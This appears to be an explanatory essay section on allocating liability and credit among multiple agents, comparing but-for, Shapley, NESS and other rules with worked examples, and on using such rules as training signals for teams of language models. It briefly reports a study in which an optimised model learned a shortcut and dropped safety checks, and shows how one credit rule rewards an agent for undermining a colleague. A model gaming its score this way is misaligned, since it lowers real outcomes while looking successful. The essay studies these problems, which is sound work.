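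Charging each camper the whole 100 would not remove the careless equilibrium. If Vincenzo is careless, Rosaria pays 100 whether or not she puts out her fire, so she saves 10 by leaving it burning. To have a reason to put it out, she needs to know that a careful camper pays nothing.

Courts have reached the but-for result. In a 1928 American case, a company had rented out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court did not treat the company as a cause of the injury. If two safety checks fail together in a team of AI agents, each failure could excuse the other in the same way.

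It is less clear how often agents would settle into shared carelessness. It is cheaper for both campers, but a camper who wrongly expects the other to be careless pays 100. Lando and Schweizer add that the problem may disappear when accidents are rare and independent. Suppose care costs 5 and a careless fire escapes only one time in ten. If both campers are careless, there is a 9% chance that only Rosaria's fire escapes, so her but-for charge averages 9, which is more than the cost of care. This is less reassuring for a team of agents that all run on one model, because He, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* that copies of a model make correlated errors.

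### When every equilibrium is efficient

Lando and Schweizer use a result they call the compensation principle. Under this principle, every equilibrium is efficient, for any number of agents, if two conditions hold. First, an agent that meets its standard of due care pays nothing. Second, the agents together always pay at least the *extra harm*, meaning the harm beyond what would have occurred if everyone had taken due care.

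1. In an equilibrium, no agent's total cost is higher than the cost of due care, because the agent could have switched to due care and paid nothing more.
2. Adding this up over all the agents, their actual care costs plus their shares come to no more than the cost of due care for everyone.
3. The shares cover at least the extra harm, so actual care costs plus the extra harm also come to no more than that.
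4. Due care is by definition the cheapest plan, so the agents' actual conduct must be equally cheap.

When the standard is fixed, the null-agent axiom guarantees the first condition and full allocation guarantees the second. The Shapley value, its weighted versions and the nucleolus therefore satisfy both, as does a cruder rule that divides the extra harm equally among the careless agents. Since all these rules pass this incentive test, the choice between them has to rest on the other axioms.

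The but-for rule meets the second condition only for some harms. In an example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units of a pollutant, but the first emits 15 and the second emits 25. The harm is the square of total emissions.

| | Second firm emits 25 | Second firm emits 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 |
| First firm emits 10 | 1,225 | 400 |

The extra harm is 1,600 − 400 = 1,200. The but-for rule charges the first firm 1,600 − 1,225 = 375 and the second 1,600 − 625 = 975, for a total of 1,350. The Shapley value averages each firm's but-for charge with the harm that firm would have added if the other had kept to its limit, which is 225 for the first firm and 825 for the second. The resulting shares are 300 and 900, which add up to the extra harm of 1,200.

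Each unit of emissions does more damage here when the other firm emits more, so the firms are complements in causing harm. In such cases the but-for rule always collects enough to cover the loss, and its equilibria are efficient. But it may collect far too much, as in the refund case, where it collects 330 for a loss of 120. Lando and Schweizer's model leaves out the drawbacks of collecting too much, but they note that excessive liability can distort how much of an activity people undertake. An operator facing a bill of 120 for one missed check might stop offering the checker.

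When agents are substitutes in causing harm, the but-for rule charges them less in total than the harm they cause. Suppose one polluting factory kills 70 fish and two kill 100, each fish is worth 1, and staying clean costs a factory 49. Both should stay clean, because that costs 98 and prevents a loss of 100. But if both pollute, the but-for rule charges each only 100 − 70 = 30, which is less than the cost of staying clean, so neither has a reason to stop. The Shapley value charges each 50, which is just enough to make stopping worthwhile. Lando and Schweizer prove that whenever a rule collects less than the harm in some situation, there are costs of care that would make that situation an inefficient equilibrium.

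In the refund case, suppose care costs A, B and C 10 each. If all three are careless, the Shapley value charges them 45, 45 and 30, so each would gain by taking care. But once A is careful, no money is lost, and B and C pay nothing for being careless. No rule that divides only actual losses can keep B checking orders that are always right, but B's check is useful only because A sometimes errs. Suppose A writes a faulty order one time in ten despite taking due care, and C applies the cap. A careless B then causes an average loss of 3 per order and bears all of it, so B will check as long as a check costs less than 3, which is also what the company should want.

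### The NESS test

American courts have another way to deal with the two fires, the NESS test, which the Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends. Under this test, an agent caused an injury if its conduct was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. That is, some group of careless agents would have been enough to cause the injury, but not without this agent. Each camper is a cause because either fire was enough by itself. If three people push a car over a cliff and any two could have done it, each is a cause because each is a necessary member of a pair.

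The test determines who is liable but not how much each should pay. Lando and Schweizer prove that if the victim can recover everything from the agents who pass the test, every equilibrium is efficient.

The NESS test and the Shapley value can assign responsibility to different people. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient lives but suffers a setback from going untreated. A death counts as 10 and the setback as 1.

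- The doctor's mistake adds 10 if the nurse is careful and nothing if she isn't, so the doctor's Shapley share is 5.
- The nurse's mistake adds 1 if the doctor is careful and removes 9 if the doctor isn't, so her share is −4.

The shares add up to the actual harm of 1. If shares can't be negative and the total can't exceed the harm, the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays for the setback because only her omission led to that injury. Under the but-for rule, neither pays. The Shapley value seems the best guide to future conduct here, since the doctor's mistake was more dangerous. Lando and Schweizer also prefer it to the NESS test, partly for this reason and partly because of its axioms.

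All of these rules assume that an investigator can work out what would have happened with due care. When that is too difficult, a court may compare the actual harm with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The first firm's charge in the emissions case would then rise from 375 to 975. This comparison still gives the campers no reason to take care, because the lodge would have burned down even if one of them had never lit a fire. Dividing the harm that the careless agents jointly caused among them avoids that problem and requires only one counterfactual, in which all of them take due care.

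### Agents that act one after another

The but-for rule works worse when agents act in sequence and the later ones can see what the earlier ones did, as is often the case with AI agents. Suppose Vincenzo leaves first and Rosaria can see whether his fire is still burning. If it is, the lodge is lost whatever she does, and she saves 10 by leaving hers burning too. Vincenzo can predict that if he is careless, Rosaria will be as well and he will pay nothing, whereas care would cost him 10. Both being careless is one of two equilibria when the campers act at once, but in sequence it is what they will do if they think ahead.

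Under the Shapley value with a fixed standard, Rosaria puts out her fire whatever Vincenzo does, because care costs her 10 and carelessness costs her at least 50. Vincenzo would therefore pay the whole 100 if he were careless, so he takes care too. Lando and Schweizer note that the compensation principle still applies when the agents act in sequence, as long as the second agent's standard doesn't depend on what the first did.

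A fixed standard can be wasteful, though. If Vincenzo is careless anyway, Rosaria spends 10 on a lodge that nobody can save. A court could instead judge her by the situation she found, excuse her, and charge him 100. Lando and Schweizer suggest that holding the first agent liable is enough in such cases, but they don't work out the theory. Their suggestion doesn't apply to the refund case, because B could still have prevented the loss after A's mistake. Under a standard that took account of the situation, B would have to do more once the order was faulty.

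*Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) considers chains in which one agent's failure disrupts all the agents after it. In one family of rules, an agent pays its full *direct* liability if the disruption starts with it, and a fixed fraction of it if the disruption starts earlier in the chain. The example here uses the refund figures of 0, 30 and 90 and a fraction of one half.

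| Disruption starts with | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| A | 37.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 120 |

B would break its agreement if doing so saved it 80, because it would bear only 75 of the total loss of 120. The agent that starts a disruption bears the whole loss only if the fraction assigned to later agents is zero.

### Efficient equilibria and penalties for improvement

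The Shapley value leads to efficient equilibria in Lando and Schweizer's model, but it violates performance monotonicity, so it can charge an agent more for doing better. The example that proved the violation had two agents with three actions each. The table shows agent 1's charge when agent 2 plays 0 and action 2 is the fixed standard of good conduct.

| Agent 1's action | Joint result | Shapley value | But-for rule |
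|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that compares all three actions will choose action 2 under either rule, unless that action is too burdensome. The charge of 1.1 for a partial improvement doesn't affect this choice, but it matters a great deal to an agent that learns by trying small changes. Moving from 0 to 1 raises that agent's Shapley charge, so it may go back to 0. Performance monotonicity concerns each such step, whereas the compensation principle concerns the final choice of agents that weigh every option. Because training usually proceeds in small steps, violating performance monotonicity is a more serious defect in a training signal than in a bill to a firm that can decide to comply.

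Triantafyllou and colleagues use the best possible conduct as their standard of good conduct. Under that standard, no level of care guarantees an agent a share of zero, so the first step of Lando and Schweizer's proof does not hold.

Take a simpler version of the earlier pilot and supervisor, with the following harm.

| | Supervisor does nothing | Supervisor intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot makes mistakes | 50 | 40 |
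| Pilot is flawless | 0 | 20 |

With the best-possible standard, the Shapley value charges the supervisor 5 for doing nothing and 10 for intervening, because intervening would have hindered a flawless pilot. The supervisor is therefore charged 5 more for preventing 10 units of harm. If this pilot can't do better, a fixed standard based on what the two agents can do requires the supervisor to intervene. The supervisor is then charged nothing if it intervenes and 10 if it doesn't.

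If the pilot could be flawless but isn't, the efficient standard is for the pilot to improve and the supervisor not to intervene. This standard would charge the pilot the whole 50 and the idle supervisor nothing. That makes sense if the pilot, or whoever trains it, responds to the charge. Otherwise, the standard discourages the supervisor from intervening when only the supervisor could have reduced the harm.

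### Which rules always have an equilibrium

Under some rules, agents never settle on a choice. Suppose two agents each choose one of two servers to work on. Agent A causes 60 units of harm wherever it works, agent B causes 20, and the rule splits responsibility for each server's harm equally among the agents on it. If they share a server, each is responsible for 40. A prefers this to the 60 it would bear alone, but B would bear only 20 alone, so B leaves whenever A joins it. The Shapley value assigns 60 to A and 20 to B in every arrangement, so neither has a reason to move.

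In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) study the general form of this problem, in which agents choose among resources, each resource produces a cost or benefit that depends on who uses it, and a rule divides that amount among the users. They ask which rules guarantee a *pure* equilibrium, one in which no agent chooses at random, for every possible set of resources and options. Among rules with full allocation, only the generalised weighted Shapley values do. These extend the weighted Shapley values by allowing some agents to take priority over others and leave them with a weight of zero. Rules without full allocation must also be Shapley values of this kind, but applied to the amounts they actually hand out.

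These rules work because they have a *potential*, a single number for each combination of choices, related to the potential that Hart and Mas-Colell used. With the ordinary Shapley value, when one agent switches to lower its own cost, the potential falls by the same amount. There are finitely many combinations, so agents that improve one at a time must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

This equilibrium may be poor. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a case in which even the best equilibrium produces only half the achievable benefit, whatever positive weights the rule uses. They contrast this with a rule that gives each agent the difference its presence makes to the total benefit. Under that rule, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, but the shares may not add up to the total.

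The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of options, so a company with one fixed workflow might find other rules just as stable. For example, any rule that meets the compensation principle's two conditions always has an equilibrium in which everyone takes due care.

### Blame as a training signal

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the rule based on an agent's presence a *difference reward*, and credit it to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. An agent's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if the agent had done something standard, such as nothing:

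reward of i = score(everyone's actual conduct) − score(i replaced by a default, others unchanged).

The but-for rule has the same structure as a difference reward, with due care in place of the default. Like that rule, a difference reward never penalises an improvement, but if two careless agents have to change together, as the campers do, neither one's reward changes when it improves alone. The Shapley value does change the agent's reward in that case, but it sometimes penalises a small improvement.

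*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for teams of language models that uses the Shapley value to divide credit for successes. The method reruns the task with different groups of agents replaced by a baseline, uses the results to divide the team's score among the agents, and divides each agent's share among its messages. After a failure, it searches for the first mistake, penalises it, and rewards later attempts to repair it. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

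If either of two agents can do the whole job, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to claim that it gives almost no credit for duplicating another agent's work. Their claim that it leaves an agent nothing to gain by undermining other agents is too optimistic. Suppose a planner can ask a database agent for the right figures, which earns the team a score of 1, or guess the figures itself, which earns 0.8.

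| Planner's choice | Planner alone | Database agent alone | Both | Planner's Shapley reward | Planner's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guesses | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the Shapley value, the planner gets more credit if it cuts out its colleague, even though the team does worse. The urgent order that bypassed B and C showed the same flaw, with blame instead of credit. Under the difference reward, the planner does better by asking its colleague.

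*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) builds Shapley-based rewards into reinforcement learning for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that the Shapley value often takes too much computation. Even simple counterfactuals are computationally demanding when each one requires generating a long text again, so the paper aims for a form of counterfactual credit that needs less computation but still discourages free-riding.

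A designer also has to decide how much weight to give blame. Mu and Najib multiply an agent's Shapley share of responsibility by a weight and subtract the result from its ordinary reward. For the two cars at the snowy junction, with a weight of 10, they report an equilibrium in which the cars brake 42% and 62.5% of the time. This calculation is mistaken because it assigns neither car any responsibility when neither brakes, although their definition gives 0.64 and 0.24.

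With the correct shares and the stated payoffs for braking, driving on and crashing, the first car always brakes and the second never does. The second car's responsibility is then 0.08, and braking would lower its payoff by 1.92 after allowing for its lower risk of a crash. It would brake only if the weight on responsibility exceeded 24. But a crash lowers the two cars' combined payoff by only 4, so such a weight would produce far more caution than the danger justifies.

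No allocation rule can correct a badly chosen measure of the team's result. He et al., who also use Shapley credit, work out when a team gains by adding a claim that has probability *q* of being true.

- If the score counts only how many true findings the team reports, any claim with *q* above zero helps.
- If each false claim costs *c* times as much as a true one earns, a claim helps only when *q* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), so the threshold is one half when *c* is 1.
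- Under the F1 score, a common measure that balances completeness against accuracy, a claim helps when *q* is above half the team's current score.

A team scored in the first way will learn to report everything, however fairly the credit is divided.

### How language models respond to their shares

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested Holmström's idea directly. An agent could do its own job and earn 0.35, or forgo that and pay a fee to uncover a danger in another agent's task. Uncovering the danger was worth 1 to the team. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that checked gave up 0.45 in total. The check was well worth making for the team, but a selfish agent would make it only if its share of the team's gain was above 45%. Malenfant varied both the share and the fee, with 3,015 decisions for each model.

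Three of the five models followed this prediction closely. The share at which they began to check differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above. How a rule divides the result can therefore determine whether a model like Sol makes a useful check.

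The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, checked more than half the time at every share. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where its share of the gain was too small to make checking worthwhile, and Opus in 46.3%, although both had correctly worked out which choice would leave them better off. Their stated reasons sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety. The theory of cost-minimising agents doesn't predict checking in these cases. Newer models have since replaced most of the five and may behave differently.

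In a second experiment, Malenfant improved the models' prompts automatically, using only the overall score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Muse had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Its success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

Another method, CREDIT, credits an agent for a check only if the check leads to a better result than the best replay without one, whichever option is dangerous. With CREDIT, Muse always checked and always succeeded, whatever the pattern. The credit rule may not be the only reason, because CREDIT also trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different dangers, which makes the shortcut useless. The trained models also kept checking when it no longer helped. With the pattern reversed, Opus still checked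 every time, although none of its checks improved the result.

Equilibrium predictions also assume that agents respond to each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put five production models into a game where a group avoids a shared loss only if its members make individual sacrifices. It compared the models' choices with the best responses to the other players and found that they cooperated without adapting. If models cooperate regardless of what others do, the choice of allocation rule may affect what developers train them to do more than how they act in a single task.

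### The rules compared

The Banzhaf index and average participation can both charge agents too little to keep them careful. With three campers whose fires could each destroy the lodge, the Banzhaf index charges each 25. If care costs each camper 30, all three stay careless, even though spending 90 on care would prevent a loss of 100. Average participation undercharges even a lone careless camper, who pays only 66.7 of the 100. Suppose there are two campers, and care costs one of them 70 and the other 5. Both should take care, but the first would rather pay the charge.

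The table assumes a fixed and efficient standard of due care. Its last column shows whether an agent's charge can rise when the agent does better but still falls short of the standard.

| Rule | Each of two campers pays if both are careless | Is due care by everyone always an equilibrium? | Can an inefficient equilibrium exist? | Can doing better raise the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division among all agents | 50 | No | Yes | No |
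| Whole harm charged to every agent | 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| But-for rule | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| NESS test, with equal shares | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Banzhaf index | 50 | Yes | Yes, with three or more agents | Yes |
| Average participation | 16.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
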